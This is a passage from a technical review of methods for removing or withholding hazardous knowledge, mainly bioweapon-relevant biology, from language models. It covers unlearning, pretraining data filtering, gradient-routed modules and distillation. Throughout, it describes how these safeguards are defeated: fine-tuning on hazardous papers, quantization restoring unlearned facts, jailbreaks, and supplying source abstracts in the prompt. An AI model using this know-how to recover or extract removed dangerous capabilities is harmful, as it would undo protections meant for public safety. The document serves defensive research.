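Knowledge can also return when someone compresses a model, as the refusals did in Perplexity's R1 1776. Suppose unlearning lowers a weight from 0.52 to 0.49, and the compressed model can store only multiples of 0.25. Both values round to 0.5, so compression undoes the change. Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined this problem in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), which Kodama and colleagues cite as evidence that erasure methods are vulnerable. Larger changes would be more likely to survive rounding, but they also risk more damage to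 the model's other knowledge.

### Erasing only what is specific to a fact

If unlearned facts return because unlearning changes representations that many facts share, a method that leaves those representations alone might last longer. Sondej and Yang (2025) developed such a method in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*. They found that making a small model forget that Paris is the capital of France also weakened its knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, by 84 per cent as much. Unlearning can make "Paris" less likely by damaging the model's representation of "capital", which training on other capitals would then repair.

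In 50 unlearning runs, Sondej and Yang compared the damage to the model's general performance with how much knowledge returned after retraining. Retraining did not restore knowledge the model had lost before its average prediction error on other text rose by 0.1 per cent, but it could restore knowledge lost after that point. They think this explains Deeb and Roger's results, which came from models with much more general damage.

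In ordinary training, the change to a layer's weights is the product of the activations entering the layer and an error signal. CIR removes the directions that are common to many texts from both before multiplying them. For an activation list *a* and a common direction *m* of length 1, the step is

*a*′ = *a* − (*a* · *m*) *m*.

Suppose *a* is (4, 3, 1) and *m* is (0.8, 0.6, 0). Then *a* · *m* is 5, and subtracting 5*m* from *a* leaves (0, 0, 1). This removes the large part that the fact shares with others, so the update acts only on the small part specific to it. In practice, Sondej and Yang remove the average direction and a few dozen others. They combine this with a training objective that makes the outputs of certain layers unlike the original ones.

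CIR was tested on Llama 3.1 8B with a version of Deeb and Roger's split test, which measures accuracy after retraining. It reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method on biology questions, and 30 times as much on cybersecurity questions. These multiples are less impressive than they sound because the competing method barely reduced accuracy. For example, a drop of 16 points is 80 times as large as a drop of 0.2 points. CIR took less than three seconds of processor time per fact.

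### An outside test of CIR

Xiao and colleagues tested CIR with the same kind of split. They also added their own technique, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which focuses the unlearning on directions with little variation. The table gives accuracy after retraining, with the recovered share in brackets, assuming chance accuracy is 25 per cent.

| Facts | Original model | RMU | CIR | CIR with MCU |
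|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 57.6% | 54.6% (91%) | 37.2% (37%) | 31.6% (20%) |
| Biology | 64.0% | 49.8% (64%) | 29.7% (12%) | 26.4% (4%) |
| Years | 68.4% | 64.3% (91%) | 39.4% (33%) | 30.9% (14%) |

CIR also did much less damage than RMU. The original model scored 65.1 per cent on the general MMLU exam, and the CIR versions stayed within half a point of that. The RMU versions scored between 45.5 and 56.8 per cent.

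These results support Sondej and Yang's main claim, and they come from a group promoting its own method. The Years dataset is especially useful because Sondej and Yang did not use it to develop CIR. But more than a third of the cybersecurity knowledge still seemed to return, and the main comparison covered only retraining, not jailbreaks or quantisation.

Some of the accuracy that retraining appeared to recover may come from guessing. Sondej and Yang found that the right answer was the longest option in 52 per cent of the cybersecurity questions on which retraining raised accuracy, compared with 14 per cent of the other questions. A model that knew none of the facts could learn to pick the longest option, so the score expected from guessing may be above 25 per cent and the recovered share lower than the table indicates.

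When Sondej and Yang used CIR to unlearn the Paris fact, the effect was about half as strong in German and Spanish as in English, 16 per cent as strong in Russian and 4 per cent as strong in Portuguese. A developer would therefore need to repeat the process in other languages. Their experiments also covered only a few hundred facts. Making a model forget all the dangerous parts of a field would mean removing far more, and would require a carefully written forget set that would itself be hazardous to publish.

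### Editing the words themselves

In *Don't Forget Your Embeddings*, Suslik, Shafran and Geva (2026) argue that other removal methods leave knowledge in a model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the network. If the embedding for "Hogwarts" still links it to magic and Harry Potter, the later layers can easily relearn the rest.

Their method, EMBER, breaks the embeddings into features that small groups of tokens share. It identifies the features that belong to the unwanted concept and subtracts them from the tokens that have them:

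new embedding = old embedding − δ · (sum of the concept's features in that token)

The number δ sets how much to subtract. One model could still answer a question about Prince Harry after the team erased Harry Potter from it.

EMBER was tested on 18 concepts, alone and combined with methods that edit later layers. The original Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 84.4 per cent of multiple-choice questions about the concepts. These are the scores after erasure and relearning.

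| Method for the later layers | Without EMBER | With EMBER |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 70% | 47% |
| CRISP, which suppresses features linked to the concept | 76% | 52% |
| SNMF, the team's own method | not given here | 35% |

Adding EMBER cut the recovered share for RMU from 76 to 37 per cent, and combining SNMF with EMBER cut it to 17 per cent. The advantage was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, where the same combination ended at about 44 per cent accuracy, compared with 73 per cent for the original model. Chance accuracy is 25 per cent.

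These figures come from EMBER's developers, whose relearning test differs from Deeb and Roger's. EMBER's developers retrained the models on paragraphs about the erased concept, which may have taught the models some of the answers again. That makes the low scores more impressive, but the recovered shares are only roughly comparable with those for CIR.

The combination of SNMF and EMBER also did more damage than CIR. On Llama, accuracy on related subjects fell from 92.4 to 76.4 per cent, and the MMLU score fell from 65.0 to 60.4. EMBER edits only the embeddings that a model uses for input text and leaves the matrix used for output text unchanged. In models designed to share one matrix for both purposes, the output matrix therefore keeps an intact copy of what EMBER erased.

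### What a failed recovery can show

Facts that retraining fails to bring back may still be in the weights. Deeb and Roger give the example of a method that hides each fact in a different part of the model. Undoing the changes for group T would then leave the facts in group V hidden.

The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, because one who stops too early might report that the knowledge is gone when it isn't. Deeb and Roger tested a model treated with RepNoise, a method meant to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. After searching many more training settings than usual, they reached the same accuracy as they did by fine-tuning the untreated model.

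A failed recovery is stronger evidence of removal when the test is better at finding knowledge that is still there. Suppose hiding and removal seem equally likely beforehand, and the test never reports a recovery when the facts are gone. If it detects hidden facts 90 per cent of the time, a failed recovery lowers the probability that they are still there from 50 to about 9 per cent. If it detects them only half the time, the probability is still 33 per cent. Nobody knows the true detection rate for a new unlearning method, because the method may hide knowledge in a way that no one yet knows how to reverse.

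Small samples add more uncertainty. Deeb and Roger put the margin of error on their accuracy figures at up to 5.5 percentage points, which is about 14 points of recovered share for a model that originally scored 65 per cent. The test also suits separate facts better than skills, because a skill such as writing computer code is hard to divide into two parts that don't help with each other.

Deeb and Roger accept that it may be safe enough to make dangerous knowledge sufficiently hard to reach. They use the stricter standard of removing it from the weights because researchers have repeatedly overestimated how well models resist jailbreaks, and a jailbreak can't reveal information that a model no longer has.

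Because researchers can rarely afford a retrained reference model, Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, conclude that there is "no true oracle for parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge held in the weights. They propose an indirect measure that needs no retraining. They ask the model each question about a subject twice, with and without the subject's name, and record the difference in its internal activity. These differences tend to point in similar directions across questions if the weights contain knowledge of the subject, and scatter if they do not.

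The measure distinguished Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models tested. After unlearning, greater scatter was associated with less recovery of knowledge when the prompt included examples, with a correlation of about −0.5. With other recovery methods, greater scatter could go with more recovery, so a developer can't use the measure by itself to certify that a model has forgotten something.

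## Never teaching it: the Deep Ignorance experiments

With data filtering, the developer trains a model from scratch without the unwanted documents, so it never learns the material. Most tests of unlearning lack such a model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), mainly from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several filtered models, each with 6.9 billion weights, and an unfiltered one for comparison. They wanted to know whether a filtered open-weight model would stay ignorant of hazardous biology when someone tried to teach it the subject.

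### What the filters removed

Each model was trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were web text, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture richer in scientific papers and worked questions.

To find hazardous documents, the team used a language model to extract 6,178 technical terms from about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology. In the first stage of filtering, a word search flagged any document containing at least two of these terms and passed the rest, more than 90 per cent, without further checks. In the second stage, a classifier trained on about 198,000 labelled documents checked the flagged ones, and those it classified as harmless were put back.

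The strong filter skips the classifier and discards everything the word search flags, which came to 8.42 per cent of the web documents and 9.36 per cent of the later mixture. The weak filter treats the web text the same way but uses the classifier on the later mixture, where it removed only 4.96 per cent. On a labelled test set, the word search caught 98 per cent of the hazardous documents, but more than half of what it flagged was harmless.

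Even when both stages ran on all the data, filtering added only 0.83 per cent to the training computation. Pretraining was the main expense. Each run took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the computing contract for all the project's pretraining came to $476,000.

### What the filtered models knew

The team measured hazardous knowledge with the biology questions from the multiple-choice proxy test WMDP, but found that a model could do well on them without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 per cent. Three other language models all picked the right option for 405 of the 1,273 questions from the answer options alone, so O'Brien and colleagues dropped those questions and kept the other 868. A second version of the test, like Shone and Dunlap's, compares the probabilities the model gives to the text of each answer.

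| Model | Hazardous biology, multiple choice | Hazardous biology, answer text | MMLU (general exam) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |

On the answer-text version, the filtered models did about as well as chance (25 per cent). General ability hardly changed. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

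A filtered model might also score badly because the filter removed exam-style text, leaving the model unfamiliar with the format. To check, the team trained the unfiltered model and a filtered one on nearly 99,000 extra multiple-choice documents, after applying the word search to them. Both scores rose by about two points and the gap stayed the same, so the low scores probably reflect a lack of knowledge. However, even the unfiltered model had limited knowledge of the subject. It scored 53 per cent on the full set of questions, while Llama 3.1 8B, a commercial model of similar size, scored 72 per cent.

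### Three hundred million tokens of fine-tuning

For comparison, O'Brien and colleagues protected copies of the unfiltered model with circuit breaking. Like RMU, this method is applied after pretraining and scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text. Before any fine-tuning, it did slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the answer-text version.

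The team then fine-tuned all the models on scientific papers about hazardous biology, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. WMDP's questions came from the same collection of papers, so even a model that started with none of this knowledge could learn relevant facts from the training text. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance at the end. Earlier safeguards added after training had typically failed within a few hundred steps, and the team puts the improvement at more than tenfold.

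Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text unrelated to hazardous biology quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not change the filtered models' scores, because they had no hidden knowledge to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues accept that 300 million tokens is not much. Anyone able to fine-tune a model for 100 steps could almost certainly run a few thousand more. They think good training text would be harder to get, since WMDP and its collections of papers cost more than $200,000 to make and cover only harmless material at the edge of the subject. Nobody has measured how much that difficulty would slow a determined attacker.

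### Why the recovery curve matters more than the starting score

A model's starting score shows only how it behaves before anyone alters it. A recovery curve, which plots the score against the amount of fine-tuning, is better evidence of what the weights contain, for the same reason that a relearning test is. The curve tends to rise steeply at first if the knowledge is hidden and gradually if it is missing.

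One way to turn the curve into a single number is to count the tokens a model needs to catch up with an unfiltered one:

*N* = the smallest *n* for which *L*(*n*) ≤ *L*₀

Here *L*(*n*) is the model's average prediction error on text about the subject after *n* tokens of fine-tuning, and *L*₀ is the error of an unfiltered model with no fine-tuning.

*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) measured *N* for models with about a billion weights, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. It also measured, before fine-tuning, how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting the right answers to medical questions.

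| Method | Extra error on medical answers at the start | Tokens needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering out documents | 1.27 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering out documents, then RMU | 4.69 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering out single tokens | 3.04 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering out documents, with suppression during pretraining | 4.09 | 2.09 million |

The model treated with RMU appeared to know the least at the start but needed only about 1.5 times as much fine-tuning as the model with filtering alone. A developer who compared only the starting scores would have chosen it over Glarou and Jaggi's own method, in the last row, which resisted fine-tuning about 14 times as long. Their method trains on the filtered data and, every 50 steps, takes one step of gradient ascent on some of the medical documents that the filter removed.

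Even 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of the model's pretraining data. These amounts are far smaller than the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies measured different things. A model probably learns the style of medical papers, which lowers its prediction error, well before it can answer medical questions.

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject is not necessarily slow to learn it, either. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) tested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models and found that the filtered model could lose its advantage even though what each model knew had not changed. Their runs were much shorter than O'Brien and colleagues', and they do not dispute that the filtered model lacked the knowledge.

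### What Anthropic's 33 per cent means

Anthropic has published a similar experiment on weapons knowledge. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data. They reported that this cut accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities by 33 per cent relative to the random baseline. The test used questions from WMDP, and accuracy fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. That is a drop of only 2.9 points, but the unfiltered model had been only 8.7 points above chance:

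(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 33%

After a correction for guessing, the unfiltered model scored about 12 out of 100 and the filtered one about 8. The filter therefore removed about a third of the little knowledge the unfiltered model had. Each score has a margin of 0.4 points, so the true reduction is very roughly 28 to 39 per cent.

The same calculation for the *Deep Ignorance* models gives a reduction on multiple choice of 42 per cent with the strong filter and 50 per cent with the weak one, so the two studies' results are closer than they look. On the answer-text version, the reduction was more than 80 per cent with both filters.

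Chen and colleagues found no significant loss in general knowledge, natural science, prose or code at this setting. They left open how well the filtered model would withstand fine-tuning.

### Filtering single words, and the effect of scale

A filter that discards whole documents also loses the harmless text in them. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed single tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. If an article about hydroponic farming has one sentence about food poisoning, their filter blanks out the medical words and keeps the rest.

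The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than a 7,000th of the computation. With document filtering instead, the figure was about a 30th. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams and often answered open questions with confident nonsense, such as the claim that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

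Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models, which matters because these 2026 experiments used smaller models than *Deep Ignorance* did. But the trend might not continue. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the filters miss.

### Errors in the labels

Something like this has happened on a small scale. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English web pages. Some of these pages contained a sentence or two of French, and the model learned basic French from them.

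It is also hard to predict how well a classifier will work. Chen and colleagues tried six ways of finding harmful documents. On machine-written test documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, narrowly ahead of a much smaller model fine-tuned for the task. But when they added Sonnet as a second check on real data, the filter stopped working, and the score on the harmful questions rose slightly for the model trained on the filtered data. They suspect that real web pages differ too much from the test documents.

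Rathi and Radford deliberately mislabelled some tokens and found that even a small increase in labelling errors made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing anything even slightly suspicious, but this also removes more useful text. The loss is mainly in neighbouring subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's billion-weight models, document filtering added 0.44 to the error on biology questions but only 0.03 on general ones. Token filtering, at the setting they used, added 1.01 on biology questions and 0.12 on general ones.

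Filtering seems to work best when it removes a broad field of knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) finds it less durable for niche scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxicity, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* reaches a similar view. O'Brien and colleagues tested two small chat models from another group, one of which had trained on data without toxic or harmful text. The filtered model complied more than the unfiltered one when the prompt included examples of harmful compliance, scoring 0.85 against 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1. They suggest that a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, but only a certain style to be abusive.

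Developers have to filter the training data before training the model. Casper and colleagues point out that they may discover a mistake in the filter only at the end of a long training run, and that correcting it can mean starting again. Some newer methods aim for similar results without a separate pretraining run for each version of a model.

### Working out what was left out

As with Bogen and colleagues' example of Spiderman, a model may be able to reconstruct a missing subject from what remains. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, illustrate this with animals:

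- cat = ears + eyes + tail
- tiger = cat + big + striped
- zebra = big + striped + gallops

Suppose a developer removes every mention of tigers from the training data. The model still learns what cats and stripes are from text about other animals, such as zebras. If a user describes a big, striped cat in the prompt, the model can then reason about tigers without knowing the word. Removing stripes as well would prevent this, but the model would no longer understand zebras.

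The argument is purely conceptual, and its example makes reconstruction look easier than it would often be. One line can define a tiger, but a laboratory procedure may depend on many details that nobody could derive from general biology. Casper and colleagues still list as an open question whether dangerous abilities can emerge from harmless data in realistic conditions.

O'Brien and colleagues tested the simpler problem of knowledge supplied in the prompt. They generated 1,000 difficult questions from the abstracts of papers on hazardous biology. Both filtered and unfiltered models answered well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. Filtering therefore offers little protection against a user who already has the right document, or whose model can find it with a search tool.

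### Models whose developers say they filtered them

OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. The model card, *gpt oss*, says the company filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, especially for hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) adds that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's researchers found one implementation of filtering ineffective in gpt-oss. Halving a dataset is also much milder than removing a subject, since important facts tend to appear in many documents.

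The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers a more recent model, describes removing sensitive personal data and sexually explicit material, and defers detection tailored to individual harms to future training. O'Brien and colleagues complain that developers who mention filtering don't explain precisely what they removed, how much they removed or how they tested the result. Outsiders can therefore rarely tell whether a released model lacks knowledge of a subject or was only trained on less material about it.

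### Adding safeguards to a filtered model

Filtering and later safeguards can each block some attacks that the other misses. When O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models could no longer answer the hazardous questions even when given the abstract. The combination also resisted misleading prompts and interference with the activations better than filtering alone. However, no model they tested withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract, and someone with an open-weight model can use both.

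The team also tried combining filtering with false information about hazardous biology, which they mixed into the last stage of training, hoping to make the true facts harder to learn. This brought no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions.

A developer may also want an ignorant model to refuse questions, since it might otherwise invent answers, and an ignorant model can still learn to do this. After the same refusal training, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused new medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing notably more ordinary questions. It seems to have learned to separate familiar text from unfamiliar text. That doesn't help with finer distinctions, and the filtered models were poor at telling neurology from infectious disease. The document-filtered model also refused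 ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

For hosted models, Rathi and Radford suggest giving the public a filtered version and vetted users a complete one. The developer could make the complete version by training the filtered model further on the removed material, which they expect to take much less compute than a second pretraining run. They also expect a filtered model to be easier to monitor, because it would have to reason at length about a subject it was never trained on, and a classifier could examine that reasoning.

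## Confining knowledge so that it can be deleted: distillation and removable modules

Data filtering produces one model with one fixed set of gaps in its knowledge. A company that wants to offer a model with virology knowledge only to a vetted laboratory needs a second pretraining run, and more runs if other customers should have other subjects. Some researchers have therefore tried to get the same effect with less compute, either by confining each sensitive subject to weights that a developer can delete, or by training a new model to imitate a finished one in a way that doesn't transfer its hidden knowledge.

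### How GRAM divides the weights

GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules) is a way of confining knowledge that researchers at the company AE Studio developed with Anthropic and published in July 2026. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, start with an untrained model. Each of its layers contains a large block of neurons, and they add small groups of extra neurons to every block. The extra neurons for one subject, across all the layers, form a module. In a model with 800 million weights, each block had 6,400 general neurons and four groups of 640. The block's output is a sum:

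output = *G*(*h*) + *m*₁ · *E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂ · *E*₂(*h*) + *m*₃ · *E*₃(*h*) + *m*₄ · *E*₄(*h*)

Here *h* is the input to the block, *G* is what the general neurons compute, and *E*₁ to *E*₄ are what the four modules compute. Each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off.

The developer labels the training text by subject. After each batch of text, the training software computes a gradient, which shows how to change each weight to improve the model's predictions. GRAM applies these changes only to some of the weights, depending on the label, while ordinary training applies them to all. With the settings for the 800-million-weight model, training works as follows on average.

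| Training text | Neurons that predict it | Weights that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| General, four batches in five | General | General |
| General, one batch in five | General and one random module | Both |
| Virology, half of the batches | General and virology module | Both |
| Virology, the other half | General and virology module | Virology module only |

The random module in the second row trains the general neurons to work with modules on or off. Anthropic's summary describes the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from virology text, but the main experiments still updated those weights on 30 or 50 per cent of the sensitive batches. Freezing them every time isolates a subject better, but the model learns less overall.

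The virology module learns from every virology batch, so it soon predicts the specialist terms well. That leaves little error for the general weights to learn from. Deleting the module removes its term from the sum in every layer, along with the facts stored in it. The general neurons continue to work because they learned to predict general text without the module. They also keep whatever they learned about viruses from general text.

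### Sixteen models from one training run

The four modules in this model covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each can be switched on or off independently, which gives 16 configurations.

| Modules left on | Configurations | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | General knowledge only |
| One | 4 | Virology |
| Two | 6 | Virology and cybersecurity |
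| Three | 4 | Everything except nuclear physics |
| Four | 1 | Everything |

Data filtering would need 16 training runs to produce the same set, and a fifth subject would double that to 32. Roland and colleagues report results for the five configurations with at most one module on, and for all four modules together. Although the GRAM model had never trained with more than one module active, it predicted virology text as well with all four on as with the virology module alone. That is a good sign for the other ten combinations, for which they report no results.

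### Children's stories

The team scored the models by how well they predict text, using a measure called the compute ratio:

compute ratio = steps an ordinary model needed to reach the same error ÷ steps in its whole training run

Suppose an ordinary model trains on everything for 10,000 steps. If GRAM without its alien module predicts stories about aliens as well as the ordinary model did at step 7,700, its ratio is 0.77. This doesn't mean that it kept 77 per cent of its knowledge of aliens, because a filtered model, which never trained on stories about aliens, also scores well. It learns English and the usual structure of a story from other stories. Whether GRAM's ratio is close to a filtered model's is therefore more informative than whether it is low.

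In the first experiment, the team trained a model with 26 million weights on two million machine-written children's stories covering 48 topics. Four topics had modules: alien encounters, deadlines, bygone eras and cultural traditions. The team compared GRAM with five separately filtered models and with MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give every possible next word equal probability on the forget set. They then tried to restore each removed topic by fine-tuning on 128 short samples of it.

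| Method | General stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

Fine-tuning raised the scores of GRAM and the filtered models by the same amount, about 0.09, as expected if both were learning the topics for the first time. MaxEnt's score returned almost to that of the ordinary model.

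The models' stories also show the effect. One prompt describes a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring noise. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small, glowing alien in the yard, but without it, GRAM had the boy see tiny robots working in the fields.

The team also varied how often the general weights learned from the four sensitive topics. Going from never to always raised the score on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04, but it also raised the score on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, so a developer has to balance performance on kept topics against how thoroughly the sensitive ones are removed.

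### Realistic subjects and larger models

The 800-million-weight model was trained on 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of the four sensitive subjects. The general scientific papers had the same format as the sensitive ones, so a low score on virology couldn't simply reflect unfamiliarity with that format.

Deleting the modules removed the subjects about as well as filtering did. Roland and colleagues then fine-tuned the models repeatedly on roughly half a million tokens from each removed subject and kept the best result. They report in their technical post that the GRAM and filtered models strongly resisted relearning the subjects, while the MaxEnt model recovered to near the level of the ordinary model.

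A simpler method did equally well here. The team trained a model on filtered data, froze it, then trained a small set of add-on weights for each sensitive subject, a technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Removing an add-on restores the filtered model. GRAM did better only in two further tests. Turning on all the LoRA add-ons at once made the model worse at every subject, and LoRA performed poorly when labels were missing. The team warns that the small amount of sensitive text favoured LoRA, whose add-ons may be too small to learn much more.

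The third experiment used models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, with more training text for the larger ones. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. Compared with an ordinary model of the same size, the larger models fell further behind on the removed subjects and recovered less after fine-tuning.

Part of that second trend comes from the experiment's design. The attacker always had about half a million tokens per subject, which, going by the team's data sizes, was about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on a subject but only about 0.2 per cent of the largest model's. The larger models were still better than the smaller ones at the removed subjects in absolute terms. The two largest sizes had only one run each. GRAM's score on retained virology was oddly high at 5 billion weights, which the team attributes to a change in how it combined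 training batches.

### When some of the labels are missing

GRAM's treatment of unlabelled text builds on a finding from *Gradient Routing* (2024), in which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the general technique of using a text's label to choose which parts of a network learn from it. They trained a small model on children's stories, sent what it learned from stories about forests and trees to extra neurons, and then deleted those neurons. When all the forest stories were labelled, data filtering resisted retraining best. When only some were labelled, gradient routing removed more than filtering did, although the model also became worse at other stories.

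The likely reason is an effect they call absorption. Training on the labelled stories makes the extra neurons good at predicting forest scenes. These neurons are also active on unlabelled forest stories and predict them well, so the rest of the network has less error to learn from. In another test, the team routed only the word "California" to one position in the model's internal activity, but that position also became associated with Oregon, Texas and Sacramento.

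Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, measured the effect with an improved version, Selective Gradient Masking. It blocks changes to the general weights directly, whereas the earlier method blocked the signal passing back through certain layers and so disturbed other parts of the network. They trained a model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to confine the Spanish. They left some of the Spanish unlabelled and calculated how much of it had leaked into the general weights:

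leakage = Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much ÷ unlabelled Spanish tokens

When a fifth of the Spanish (144 million tokens) was unlabelled, the model after deletion predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent. Filtering has 100 per cent leakage by this definition, because the model learns normally from any text the filter misses. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. If that trend continued, it would ease Rathi and Radford's worry about what larger models might learn from passages a filter misses.

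The same team then used Selective Gradient Masking to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's own topic classifier. Many articles on medicine or chemistry contain some biology but are not labelled as biology. The method removed more biology than filtering did at the same level of general performance. The model needed 92 million tokens of biology text to relearn the subject. A model trained without biology articles needed 85 million, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and environmental articles as well needed 92 million. A model treated with RMU needed only 13 million. Selective Gradient Masking required about 5 or 6 per cent more computation to reach the same general performance.

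To test GRAM, Roland and colleagues removed half the labels from the training data of a model with 400 million weights. With GRAM, every module was active on unlabelled text and every weight could be updated. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA, which both had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM scored slightly lower on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99.

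The essay *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* favours gradient routing partly because it tolerates dangerous text mislabelled as safe. That seems right when the errors are random, as they were in GRAM's test. But real classifiers tend to miss unusual text, and a module trained on typical virology papers may not absorb a laboratory procedure described in slang on a web forum. The team lists such errors as a question for future research.

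### A removable part for every article

Four modules suit four broad subjects, but a privacy or copyright request may concern a single document. A model can't have a separate module for each of millions of documents. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, instead let documents share neurons in different combinations. Their models, called NULLs, have general neurons that are always active and a pool of "sink" neurons. One model had 500 general neurons and 8,000 sinks in each layer. Each of Wikipedia's roughly six million articles activated 100 sinks, picked by a random-number generator seeded with the article's title.

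Two articles share, on average, 100 × 100 ÷ 8,000 = 1.25 sinks per layer. A fact that appears in only one article therefore meets little interference in that article's sinks, while training on any article changes the general neurons. The sinks learn the fact first, which leaves little training signal for the general neurons to learn it too. The general neurons instead learn facts that many articles repeat.

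To make the billion-weight model forget an article, the team switched from that article's sinks to those of the most similar article. They then tested the model on facts with one word or phrase missing. Most facts found only in the forgotten article disappeared, and facts it shared with others stayed. Some facts unique to the article also survived, but a model retrained without the article could infer those too. Gradient ascent and NPO damaged the shared facts about as fast as the unique ones.

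The team trained a second model on web text and the seven Harry Potter books. Given the first line of the series, it wrote about Hogwarts with the books' sinks on and about a city council meeting with them off. When the team fine-tuned it on part of the books, its predictions of the rest improved at the same pace as those of a model that had not been trained on the books. Fine-tuning reversed unlearning by NPO within ten steps. On four general tests, a NULLs model averaged 56.0 per cent and a standard model 55.5.

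Turning sinks off leaves the weights in place, so anyone who has the full model and can reproduce the choice of sinks could turn them back on. Ghosal and colleagues note that a developer can instead permanently set the sinks' weights to zero. But articles share sinks, so erasing one article this way removes about 1.25 per cent of every other article's sinks, and erasing 100 would remove around 72 per cent of the pool. Permanently deleting many articles would require a much bigger pool or less overlap.

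The developer must also decide before training what counts as one source. If the model is divided by article, it is hard to delete what it learned about a person whom hundreds of articles mention.

### Copying a suppressed model into damaged weights

Most existing models have no modules or sinks, so a developer who wants to remove knowledge from them has to find where it is stored. Even testing whether an unlearning method changes the right weights is difficult. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a test by using a form of masked training to store personal details in known weights. It divides the profiles containing these details into six groups, three to forget and three to keep, and gives each group its own set of weights.

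Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, avoid having to locate the knowledge by using distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher. In their first experiment, the teacher had never learned Korean. One student already knew Korean, and another started from random weights. After distillation, both students matched the teacher's output almost perfectly on Korean and English text. But when the team fine-tuned them on Korean, the student that had once known it learned it much faster than the other, which was about as slow as the teacher.

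Their method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), has three steps:

1. Suppress the unwanted knowledge with an ordinary unlearning method. The result is the teacher.
2. Copy the teacher and damage all the copy's weights.
3. Train the damaged copy to imitate the teacher until it works properly again.

The damage in the second step follows a formula:

new weight = (1 − α) · old weight + α · β · random number

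If a weight is 0.50, the random number is 0.30, α is 0.6 and β is 0.1, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.218. If α is zero, nothing changes, and if α and β are both 1, every weight in the copy is replaced by a random number. More damage makes the hidden knowledge harder to recover, but repairing the copy takes more compute.

The copy learns only from the teacher's outputs, which no longer show the unwanted knowledge, so the repair rebuilds English but does not train the copy to rebuild Korean. The result depends on how well the first step worked. In a test on arithmetic, RMU was worse than MaxEnt at suppressing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction, and the student distilled from the RMU model was also less resistant.

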